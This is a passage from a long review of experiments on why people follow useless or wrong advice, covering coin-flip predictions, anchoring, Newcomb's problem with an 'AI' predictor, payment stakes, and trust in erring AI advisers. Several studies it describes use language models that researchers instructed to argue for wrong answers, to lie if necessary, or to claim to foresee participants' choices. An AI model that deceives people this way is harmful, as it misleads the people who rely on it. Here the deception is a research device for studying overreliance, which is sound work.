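Anna loses her reason for taking R if the adviser cannot know what the box holds. Experimenters can create this situation by offering people advice or predictions that could not help them. Many people use them anyway, though not always for Anna's reason.

### Paying for predictions of a coin flip

In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore tokens to bet on five coin flips. Students doubled their stake if they bet correctly and lost it if they didn't. To show that the flips were fair, the researchers used the students' own coins, changed the coin twice, and had a different student flip it each time. Each student had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting,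 or open it for free after the flip.

For each flip, the researchers had put "heads" in half of the envelopes and "tails" in the other half. Whichever way the coin landed, about half of the students would see a correct first prediction, and about a quarter would see two in a row. Each student had a 6.25 percent chance of seeing four in a row, and 23 students did. The British magician Derren Brown had used the same method on television to appear to predict horse races.

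The researchers set aside 55 students who bought the first prediction, since these students may have believed from the start that coin flips are predictable. Of the others, about 9 percent of those whose first prediction was correct bought the second. After four correct predictions, 43 percent bought the fifth. That was ten people at most, but the share who bought rose after each correct prediction. Students who had seen a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions hardly ever bought one.

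Buyers mostly trusted the predictions they had bought. In the last round, 21 of 29 followed the prediction in the envelope when they bet. Buyers also bet an estimated 27 to 51 percent more than other students in the last three rounds, although the difference was not statistically significant in the fourth round.

### Luck that looks like skill

Powdthavee and Riyanto think the students mistook luck for skill. They draw on a model by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, in which people underestimate how often chance produces long runs. Someone who sees a few correct predictions at first expects the run to end. If it continues, they conclude that luck can't explain it and expect more correct predictions, a mistake known as the hot hand fallacy. The model assumes that people are unsure whether skill plays a part, as they might be with a fund manager. Surprisingly, this also happened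 with coin flips.

The students seemed to think differently about the coin and the envelopes. They were about 30 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after a run of heads, as though tails were due, but buyers who had seen a run of correct predictions bet that the next one would also be correct.

However, buying a prediction after such a run isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a student thinks there is a small chance *q* that the experimenters have rigged the envelopes to be always right, and that otherwise the predictions are no better than guesses. On a bet of *b* tokens, following the envelope gains *bq* tokens on average. For a bet of 100 tokens, which students in Singapore could afford, the prediction is worth its price of 10 tokens if *q* is above 10 percent. Four correct predictions in a row are 16 times as likely if the envelopes are rigged, so a student who initially put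 the chance of rigging at 0.7 percent should put it at about 10 percent by the last round.

This might also explain why 17 percent of students bought the last prediction after seeing four incorrect ones. Predictions that are always wrong are as useful as ones that are always right, because a buyer can bet against them. The evidence is mixed on whether these students did so.

Powdthavee and Riyanto acknowledge that students may have suspected a trick. When they asked the students in Singapore for their reasons, those who had seen four correct predictions mainly said that the earlier predictions had been correct, and didn't mention a trick. But that answer doesn't explain why a student expected the next prediction to be correct.

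Other motives fit the results less well. Students who only wanted to please the experimenters should have bought predictions regardless of what they had seen before. Curiosity was a poor reason to pay, because everyone could open the envelope for free a minute later. Some students may have wanted to avoid the regret of ignoring a correct prediction, or to have something else to blame if they lost. A run of correct predictions could well strengthen the desire to avoid regret.

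### When students knew how the predictions worked

A later experiment ruled out a trick for some of the participants. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the coin flips with 750 students in Singapore. Half of the groups saw a diagram before the first bet that showed how the researchers had divided the predictions among the envelopes. In addition, some students paid the experimenters for predictions as before, while others got them by donating the same 10 tokens to the charity CARE International. The table shows how many students paid or donated after an unbroken run of correct predictions:

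| Group | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, no explanation | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Paying, method explained | 12% | 16% |
| Donating, no explanation | 68.4% | 90% |
| Donating, method explained | 31.6% | 45.5% |

Explaining the method greatly reduced the number of students who paid. This suggests that many buyers in the first experiment had believed some unknown skill or trick was behind the predictions. Only 44 students saw four correct predictions, about 11 in each group, so the 16 percent who still paid were about two people.

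The explanation cut demand by roughly half among both payers and donors. Nearly half of the informed students still donated after four correct predictions, but many more people were willing to donate than to pay in the first place. Powdthavee and colleagues instead conclude that transparency works less well when people donate. They suggest that these students saw the donation as an investment in good karma that would keep their luck going, or overestimated their control over chance events.

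A simpler explanation is that donating costs less than it seems to, because donors also value the good it does. Someone who values giving 10 tokens to charity at 9 tokens will donate if the prediction is worth just one token to them. This would explain why donating was more popular, but not why informed students donated more often after a run of correct predictions, which they had good reason to see as luck. Either they didn't fully accept what they had been told or they felt they were on a lucky streak, but the groups are too small to tell which.

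### Numbers that are hard to ignore

Advice can also influence people who don't intend to use it. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants moved their estimates towards advice even when they were told it was useless. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants meant to use the advice. They attribute it to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

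Schultze's earlier doctoral thesis, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), found that people could not fully discount numbers even when the instructions described them as random and computer-generated. This was partly because people thought the numbers had some value, and partly because of how people search their memory. Suppose someone thinks a bridge opened in 1930 and then sees the random number 1890. They wonder whether 1890 could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it, such as other iron bridges from that time, and they revise their answer to 1922. They have given the random number a weight of 0.2 without deciding to trust it.

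Schultze and colleagues also found that this pull did not depend on the quality of the advice. It therefore probably adds to the weight people give good advice too, and a positive weight of advice does not by itself show that someone relied on the advice. Anchoring may partly explain why people give some weight even to advice described as low-quality. "Take R" contains no number to anchor on, but hearing it might similarly lead someone to think of reasons why R could be the better box.

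### Newcomb's problem

Some people give up a sure gain because of a prediction about themselves, even when they don't know what the prediction is. The experiments on this are based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

You can see $1,000 in one box, and a second box is closed. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is usually right has already guessed what you will do. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Your choice now cannot change what is inside.

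According to causal decision theory, you should choose the action with the best effects. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. A friend who could see inside would always want you to take both.

According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the closed box is a sign that the predictor expected this and put the million in it. Defenders of this view point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

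Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses an imaginary medical case to defend taking both boxes. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking might as well smoke, even though deciding to do so is a sign that they have the lesion. Evidential theorists often reply that the desire to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. Neal answers with a version in which everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects how people make decisions. The decision to smoke is then evidence of the lesion, but Neal still thinks it is pointless to abstain just to avoid that evidence.

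Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail. You then couldn't be sure that you weren't the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so causal decision theory would also recommend taking only that box.

The two theories disagree only if the predictor is accurate enough. If the sure amount is *S*, the possible larger amount is *L* and the predictor is right with probability *p*, evidential decision theory values taking the closed box alone at *pL* and taking both at *S* + (1 − *p*)*L*. It therefore recommends the closed box alone if

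$$p > \frac{L+S}{2L}$$

With $1,000 and $1 million, this is 50.05 percent, barely better than a coin toss.

### Giving up a dollar because of an "AI" prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies based on this problem, with 1,305 participants. In the first two, box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted the participant would take B alone, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants kept the money they took. The instructions explained that the contents were already final, but gave no information about the AI's accuracy.

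The AI didn't recommend anything, and participants chose without knowing its supposed prediction, so someone who took B alone was not following advice. The studies are relevant because these people gave up a visible gain, apparently because they believed the AI could predict their choice. The researchers had not actually used any algorithm to make predictions.

For comparison, other participants faced the same payoffs with a random device in place of the AI. In the first study, the device was a picture of a spinning wheel, and the AI was a cartoon robot whose eyes followed the cursor. In the second, some participants saw only the words "AI system", and others first chatted with a language model about their purchases and attitude to luck. The researchers had instructed the model to end the chat by saying that it knew what the participant would do next.

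The third study used three imaginary situations instead of money. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job. It made an offer only if it had predicted that they wouldn't interview elsewhere. The participant then had to accept or decline an interview with another company. Declining corresponds to taking B alone.

| Study | What determined the result | Gave up the sure gain |
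|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| | AI with a cartoon robot | 41.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random device | 15.3% |
| | AI, label only | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people, imaginary) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI prediction | 26.7% |
| | Human expert's prediction | 36.6% |

The label "AI system" was as effective as a conversation designed to make people feel understood. Participants who gave up the dollar lost money whatever the AI had predicted. In the first two studies, participants' choices would have earned them about 11 percent less than always taking both if the AI had always predicted they would take B alone, and about 43 percent less if it had always predicted they would take both.

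Human experts had a larger effect than the AI, so the effect is not unique to AI. People's dislike of AI may explain part of the difference. Some participants objected to companies that use AI to judge candidates, which gave them a reason to accept the other interview regardless of how accurate they thought the AI was.

In the fourth study, 201 people played the AI version five times and saw the result each time. The AI always predicted that half of them would take B alone and that the other half would take both. Among those predicted to take both, the share taking B alone fell from roughly half to 30.6 percent by the last round. That was still twice the 15.3 percent who did so with a random device in the second study.

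Naito and Shirado describe this as an effect that persists through repeated failures, but the AI's predictions were wrong only for participants who took B alone and correct for those who took both. Only participants who chose B alone every time saw it fail in every round, and they also earned nothing. No group in the fourth study played repeatedly with a random device, so the comparison is between a fifth choice in one study and a single choice in another.

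The AI's accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent during the study, although it never changed its predictions. Its accuracy rose because more people in the second group began taking both boxes. An onlooker could easily have mistaken this for an improvement in the AI.

### Were people reasoning from the evidence?

Naito and Shirado think the AI led people to reason evidentially, treating their own choice as a sign of what was in box B. With amounts of $1 and $3, the formula above gives an accuracy threshold of two-thirds. After choosing, but before learning the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly. Their average estimates were below that threshold, at 62.1 percent in the group that saw only the label and 62.9 percent in the group that had chatted.

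For someone who believes the AI is right 62.5 percent of the time, the evidential calculation values B alone at about $1.88 and both boxes at about $2.13. Most such people should take both on either theory. Some participants must have given estimates above two-thirds, and they could have had good evidential reasons to take B alone. But if this explained the result, those who took B alone should have thought the AI more accurate than those who took both did, and their estimates showed no statistically reliable difference in either group.

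Naito and Shirado argue that people also differ in "internal coherence", or how far they expect their final choice to match the one they anticipated. Someone who thinks the AI has read their intentions may still feel free to change their mind at the last moment and take both. Of the several models the researchers compared, the one that best explained people's choices combined causal and evidential reasoning, and in it greater coherence led to more evidential reasoning.

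However, they estimated coherence from the same choices it was supposed to explain, instead of measuring it. The model gave an 82.6 percent probability that coherence was higher with the AI than with the random device, which they acknowledge is not decisive. Coherence also doesn't solve the threshold problem, because even someone who is certain to do what they intended should take both if they think the AI is right only 62.5 percent of the time.

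Some participants seem to have been confused. One thought the AI would see them as cautious, so they decided to "do the opposite of what the AI would expect". But if the AI expected a cautious person to take both boxes, box B was empty, and taking only that box would earn nothing. At least two others gave similar reasons. They were trying to outguess the AI, as they might an opponent in rock, paper, scissors, and neither decision theory supports what they did.

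In exploratory analyses, participants who reported a greater liking for risk were more likely to take B alone. This may be because taking both was sometimes described as the "safe" option and B alone as a gamble, even though taking both includes everything in B. On the evidential calculation, liking risk is no reason to take B alone. B alone pays $0 or $3 and both boxes pay $1 or $4, so the good and bad results differ by $3 either way. The exploratory analyses also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to take B alone, which counts against the idea that only those who misunderstood AI did so.

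The random device shows how many people give up a dollar for no good reason. Its result had nothing to do with what they would choose, so taking B alone lost them $1. Yet 26 percent did it in the first study and 15.3 percent in the second, even though everyone in both studies had to pass a comprehension check. Slips, misunderstandings and a taste for gambling probably account for much of this. The share who took B alone was between 15 and 30 percentage points higher with the AI than with the random device. Only that difference can be an effect of the AI, and some of it may also come from mistakes, because guessing what an AI predicted you would do is more confusing than guessing how a wheel will land.

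Participants may also have doubted that the contents of box B were final. Online, they couldn't check that the computer wouldn't fill the box after they clicked. If it did, taking B alone would cause $3 to appear. Someone who puts the chance of this at more than one in three should take B alone even if they consider only what their choice causes, since a one-in-three chance of gaining $3 is worth the dollar they give up. One participant in the third study declined the other interview so as not to "jeopardize getting an offer", although the company had already made its decision.

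### An earlier experiment with a stated accuracy

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried a version of Newcomb's problem in 1992 that dealt with some of these difficulties. As Neal describes it, 40 people first answered dozens of questions about the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters then claimed that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points and box B might hold 250. So that the program couldn't change its prediction, participants told a person their choice before pressing a key to see the result.

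Participants were also given the program's supposed record, in which 92 percent of earlier participants who took B alone had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. On the evidential calculation, B alone was therefore worth 230 points and both boxes were worth 62.5. This time 65 percent took B alone. That fits evidential reasoning much better than the results with an AI of unknown accuracy did, though about a third of participants still took both.

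Shafir and Tversky suggested another explanation, that people who are uncertain may not think through each possibility in turn. In their prisoner's dilemma questions, some people defected when they knew the other player had cooperated and when they knew the other player had defected, but cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done. Similarly, someone who would take both boxes if they knew that B was full, and also if they knew that it was empty, might take only B because they haven't considered the two cases separately.

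Neal doubts that this was a real Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, and the points at stake were worth only about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money. They had little reason to question the claimed accuracy or think for long, and the session took about 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether they believed the accuracy figures applied to them personally. Neal considers this belief essential, because someone who thinks they are unusual has no reason to treat a predictor's general record as evidence about their own box.

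Most of these objections apply equally to Naito and Shirado's first two studies, which also used a fictitious predictor and a few dollars, and gave participants no accuracy figure to apply to themselves. The objections are serious if the aim is to learn which decision theory people accept after careful thought, but they matter less for explaining why someone would give up a small amount of money without a clear reason, since most people who do so won't have thought about it for long either.

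Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal disagrees and expects that many people would take only one. Naito and Shirado's participants thought on average that the AI was right a little more than 60 percent of the time, and over 40 percent of them took only box B, even though their payoffs made this a worse bet than in Nozick's version.

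## Do people follow the advice because too little is at stake?

A mistake that costs five cents is hardly worth avoiding. Edith, who took R because she wasn't paying attention, would probably have looked more carefully if the boxes had shown $1,000 and $950. If many participants are like her, an experiment with small amounts may reveal little about what the people in it think of the adviser.

### The flat-payoff criticism

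Experimental economists long debated whether low stakes could explain how people bid in auctions. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A lower bid leaves the winner more profit but makes winning less likely. Laboratory bidders consistently bid more than would maximise their average earnings. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) argued that researchers should judge these mistakes by the earnings bidders lose instead of by how far the bids are from the ideal. He concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory that bidders try to maximise their average earnings.

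Suppose four people bid for an object that is worth a different amount to each of them, with every value from $0 to $10 equally likely. In theory, each should bid three-quarters of what the object is worth to them. Someone who values it at $6 should bid $4.50, which earns 32.4 cents on average. Bidding $4.80 earns 31.5 cents, so bidding 30 cents too much lowers average earnings by less than one cent. Payoffs like these are flat, meaning that earnings barely change near the best choice.

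Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose work Harrison had mainly criticized, pointed out that he had looked only at median losses. Most bids have little chance of winning, so changing them costs little on average, but the losses on the other bids add up. In one series of experiments, bidders' profits averaged $22.48 per experiment. They would have averaged $48.42 if the bidders had followed the simple theory.

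They also pointed out that someone who cares only about money should choose the better option, however small its advantage. If people choose differently when more is at stake, they must also care about something besides money. The same reasoning applies to the boxes.

Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, then raised the payoffs to as much as 20 times the normal level, so that a bidder could earn up to $250. The bids became less scattered but were still too high, so low stakes had explained some of the scatter but not the overbidding. Smith and Walker found a similar pattern in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (1993), a survey of 31 studies. Larger rewards reduced the scatter in virtually all of the studies, but moved the average towards the theory's prediction in only some.

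### How often would someone with no trust take R?

A logistic choice rule is a common way to model people who usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. If taking R costs *c* dollars more than it is worth to the decision-maker, one such rule is

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10c}}$$

Someone who doesn't trust the adviser and has no other reason to take R loses five cents by taking it. According to this rule, they take it 38 percent of the time, but only 0.7 percent of the time if they would lose 50 cents.

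The number 10 is an assumption about how sensitive people are to money. If it were 100, the same person would take R only 0.7 percent of the time even at a cost of five cents. Error rates varied a lot in the experiments described earlier. None of 20 students chose a worse option in the coordination game without advice, while 26 percent of participants gave up a dollar when a random wheel determined what was in the box. This variation is another reason to include a comparison group with no adviser.

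Noise of this kind can't explain everything. If R seems worse to someone, they should take it less than half the time. If 60 percent of people take R and their motives are similar, the rule implies that those motives are worth about nine cents to each of them, four cents more than R costs.

Raising all the amounts tenfold would help to identify the motives. L would then show $10, R would show $9.50, and the possible extra would be $10. The table assumes that Ben's curiosity is still worth eight cents to him and that refusing still costs Carla seven cents' worth of embarrassment:

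| Decision-maker | Takes R with the original amounts | Takes R with amounts ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| No trust or other motive | 38% | 0.7% |
| Anna, who sees a 10 percent chance of the extra | 62% | 99% |
| Ben, who is curious | 57% | 1.5% |
| Carla, who finds it awkward to refuse | 55% | 1.3% |

With the original amounts, these people behave similarly, so it would take a large experiment to tell them apart. When the amounts are larger, only Anna still takes R, because the gain she expects grows with the cost.

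The assumption about Ben and Carla may be wrong. A box that might hold $10 is probably more interesting than one that might hold $1, and refusing could be more awkward if the adviser seems to be offering something valuable. In the die-roll experiments by Sah and colleagues, fewer people followed the advice when it cost them more, but only if the stranger had not disclosed a conflict of interest.

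### Carelessness, saved effort and cheap pleasures

Low stakes can make people careless, as Edith was. They can also make it sensible to accept advice without working out the answer. And they let people like Ben and Carla satisfy their curiosity or avoid embarrassment while risking very little, which isn't a mistake.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 studies and draws a similar distinction. Money sometimes makes people try harder, but it can also make them give up other goals. In one study, 31 percent of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer, but only 9 percent did so when they had to pay. The people who didn't have to pay may have said yes to please the experimenter. In another type of experiment, people repeatedly bet on whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes on 60 percent of the time, they should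 always bet on red, but many sometimes choose green, perhaps because they are bored. They bet on red more often when they can earn more.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when it makes sense to accept an AI system's advice to save effort. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *h* the probability that you would be right on your own, and *e* the cost of the effort. If you gain *r* for a correct answer and lose *l* for a wrong one, you should accept the advice when

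$$a \geq h - \frac{e}{r + l}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns six cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and a person would give up one cent to avoid thinking about the question. If they would be right 80 percent of the time on their own, they should accept advice that is right only 64 percent of the time. If a correct answer earned $6, they should accept advice only if it were right at least 79.8 percent of the time. Accepting the less accurate advice is reasonable when only six cents are at stake, though an experimenter might call it overreliance.

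This reason hardly applies to the two boxes, because it takes no effort to see that $1.00 is more than $0.95. It matters much more when people have to study an image or solve a puzzle.

More effort doesn't always improve people's decisions. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which participants predicted which students had won honours. The experimenters gave some of them a formula that was right 70 percent of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66 percent right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. Payment can therefore lead people to reject good advice, so if people follow advice less when they are paid, that doesn't prove they were careless when they were unpaid.

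### Paying people to doubt a wrong AI

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could see answers from an AI model. The researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

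In the first two experiments, participants earned nothing for being right. Those without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in one experiment and 44 percent in the other. Those who could consult the AI declined 6 and 3 percent, respectively.

In the other three, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining:

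| Study | Money per question | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | $0.10 | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | $0.10 | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | $0.10 | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people made them rely on the AI somewhat less. In Study 3, which reminded them of the payments at every question, their average number of requests for advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of a possible six. In Study 2, which explained the payments only at the start, it fell from 5.44 to 4.93. In Study 4, the AI's answers appeared automatically, so participants could improve only by rejecting them. Some participants may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But few probably did, because the payments in Studies 3 and 4 did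 not improve accuracy among people without the AI.

Even with money at stake, participants who had the AI rarely said "I don't know". In Study 3, the payment rule implies that they lost about 36 cents on average, a large amount by the standards of the experiment, while those without the AI lost about three cents. Participants could have avoided any loss by saying "I don't know" to every question.

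Low stakes don't seem to be the main reason people follow the advice. Under these payments, it makes sense to answer if you think you are more than 50 percent likely to be right. In Study 2, participants who had the AI and were playing for money rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it. Participants with the AI were mistaken to believe it, but if their ratings were sincere, they had good reason to answer, and larger payments would only have made answering more attractive.

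Participants could win or lose at most $0.60 in total. That was a lot compared with their base pay of £0.30 but still a small sum, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes would have made more people decline. If participants couldn't end up with a negative bonus, they had even less reason to worry about wrong answers.

The researchers also didn't ask participants to answer before seeing the advice, so it is unclear how often the advice surprised them. But across the unpaid groups, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without the AI and only 9.2 percent with it, so some participants must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

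### Pay with feedback, and the threat of losing money

Money and feedback together had a larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave. Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be wrong on some puzzles. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the group with neither bonuses nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92 percent of the time compared with 88 percent.

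Participants probably thought harder when they had a reason to. On a puzzle for which the assistant wasn't available, 64 percent of those with money and feedback were right, compared with 42 percent of the others. But feedback can reveal that an assistant is unreliable, which would make people more sceptical of it even if they earned nothing. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of thinking harder.

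In the first experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 85 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI prediction that was wrong about half the time, and then judged again. Some expected a fixed payment. Others would lose part of a possible bonus for each mistake, $0.80 out of $2 on half of the reviews and $0.10 out of $1 on the rest.

Participants who stood to lose $0.80 per mistake switched to correct AI advice more often than those on fixed pay, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. Those who stood to lose $0.10 were worse at resisting it than those on fixed pay. Final judgements were right only 48 or 49 percent of the time under every payment scheme, about the same as guessing. At that rate, participants could expect to make about four mistakes in eight reviews, and at $0.80 each, three were enough to lose the whole $2. Anyone who suspected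 they had already lost it had little reason to be careful with the remaining reviews.

In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. This time, the threat of losses did not make people significantly more likely to switch to correct advice, and the $0.10 penalty again made them worse at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high, but these results are mixed, and the payment scheme did not significantly affect accuracy in either experiment.

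### A few pence for thinking independently

Holstein and colleagues varied what people were paid for but kept the most they could earn the same. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's suggestion and could either accept it or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer and accepted 51 percent of the suggestions. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence for classifying the image themselves, and accepted 13 percent. A third group could earn a 6-pence bonus for independent answers, but only on images where the AI was unsure, and accepted 20 percent.

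Many people who accept an AI's advice in such an experiment evidently aren't strongly attached to it, since a few pence are enough to make them do something else. But some still used the advice after formally declining it. Participants in the second group often chose to classify an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, and several admitted that they did this for the bonus. The payments had a large effect on how often people formally accepted the advice but very little effect on accuracy, which was 64.3 percent in the first group, 63.2 percent in the second and 65.3 percent in the third.

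### When a month's income is at stake

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested a far larger payment than any of these in *Cognitive Biases*. They asked 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that often lead people into well-known errors. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. Students spent about 40 percent longer on each question when $130 was at stake, but they did significantly better on only one of six types of task, the puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. Even at the highest stakes, between 40 and 90 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the task.

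Two of the errors are relevant to advice, although nobody gave the students any. One was anchoring. Students first turned part of their phone number and birth year into a number close to either 20 or 80, and then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Their estimates moved towards the arbitrary number, and the larger bonus did not significantly improve their accuracy. If anchoring also explains why people give weight to useless advice, raising the stakes may not help much.

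The other error was ignoring how rare something is. One question was about a disease that affects 1 percent of women, and a test that detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of being ill, but most students gave a much higher figure. A decision-maker who hears "take R" faces the same kind of calculation, because hidden dollars are rare and advisers make mistakes. Someone who forgets that hidden dollars are rare will overestimate the chance of finding one, and will probably still do so if the boxes contain a month's income.

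Larger stakes should therefore remove much of the carelessness, and mild curiosity or embarrassment should no longer be enough to make people follow the advice. Raising the stakes is much less likely to correct a false belief about the adviser, and someone with such a belief may follow the advice more eagerly when the possible gain is larger.

The experiments with AI advice give a rough idea of how much weak incentives can explain. Payments of $0.10 a question reduced requests for a wrong AI's advice by 9 to 14 percent. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, $0.20 a puzzle, the lottery tickets and feedback together reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 80 to 58 percent, a fall of a little more than a quarter. Larger payments might well have had a larger effect. For the two boxes, where taking R costs only five cents, carelessness could plausibly account for a substantial minority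 of the people who take it. If most people take R with the advice but few do without it, they must have some reason besides carelessness.

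## How do people treat surprising or wrong advice from AI systems?

In the experiments on stakes, most people who followed a wrong AI assistant seem to have believed it. They may have already trusted AI, or the assistant's record or explanations may have convinced them. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

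### Five conversations with one adviser

A chatbot can argue for its advice and answer objections, which most advisers in laboratory experiments can't do. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with such an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was about someone in a canoe on a swimming pool who takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. Does the water level rise or fall? (It falls.)

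Participants then discussed five of their answers with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and to lie if necessary. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

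In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question participants were very unsure of, with average confidence just over 20 percent. Participants who received feedback adopted the adviser's answer 95 percent of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent.

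The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers left out the half-right adviser. They also gave some students only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer:

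| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38 and 48 percent is not statistically significant, so students didn't necessarily prefer the bad adviser. When nobody told them the adviser's record, it made no detectable difference.

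Switching was probably sensible, even though the 67 percent may look like the worst case of overreliance. These students had just seen the adviser get four questions out of four right, and had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across all the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. If a student's confident answers are right 55 percent of the time, and an adviser with a perfect record over four questions is right five times out of six, then the adviser is right in about 80 percent of their disagreements, assuming their mistakes are independent. The students who switched lost a correct answer because the researchers had arranged for a reliable adviser to become unreliable.

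The students who followed the consistently wrong adviser and got no feedback are harder to defend, because they had some evidence against it. During the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with students who got no feedback, they accepted its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right but only 48 percent if it was wrong. They could apparently tell that some of its arguments were bad, yet by the fifth conversation, students who had heard only false claims were no more sceptical than the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Many participants in the experiment with coloured balls also failed to revise their opinion of the adviser.

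### Trust that people bring and trust that an adviser earns

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than earned. In their fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with an AI adviser in the first conversation adopted its answer 83 percent of the time. After four correct answers, the figure was 90 percent, which was not a significant increase.

That comparison probably understates what a good record adds, because the adviser argued for the truth in about 80 percent of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers hadn't planned, the share rose from 74 to 90 percent. This increase was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the adviser was right.

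People may also adopt an answer after a conversation without trusting the adviser. A good explanation of why the water level falls may convince someone who has no opinion about who gave it. The one-line hints better measure the trust people start with, because they contain only the AI's assertion. About 30 percent of the students who received feedback followed the first hint that contradicted them, although they were confident in their own answers. By the fourth hint, the share was 28 percent if the earlier hints had been right and 4 percent if they had been wrong.

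The hints therefore support the claim that people lose trust more easily than they gain it, but they also suggest that people start with fairly modest trust. Most people who were confident in their answer kept it when an AI system contradicted it without explanation. The much higher figures come from conversations, where trust and persuasion are hard to separate.

### AI advisers and human advisers

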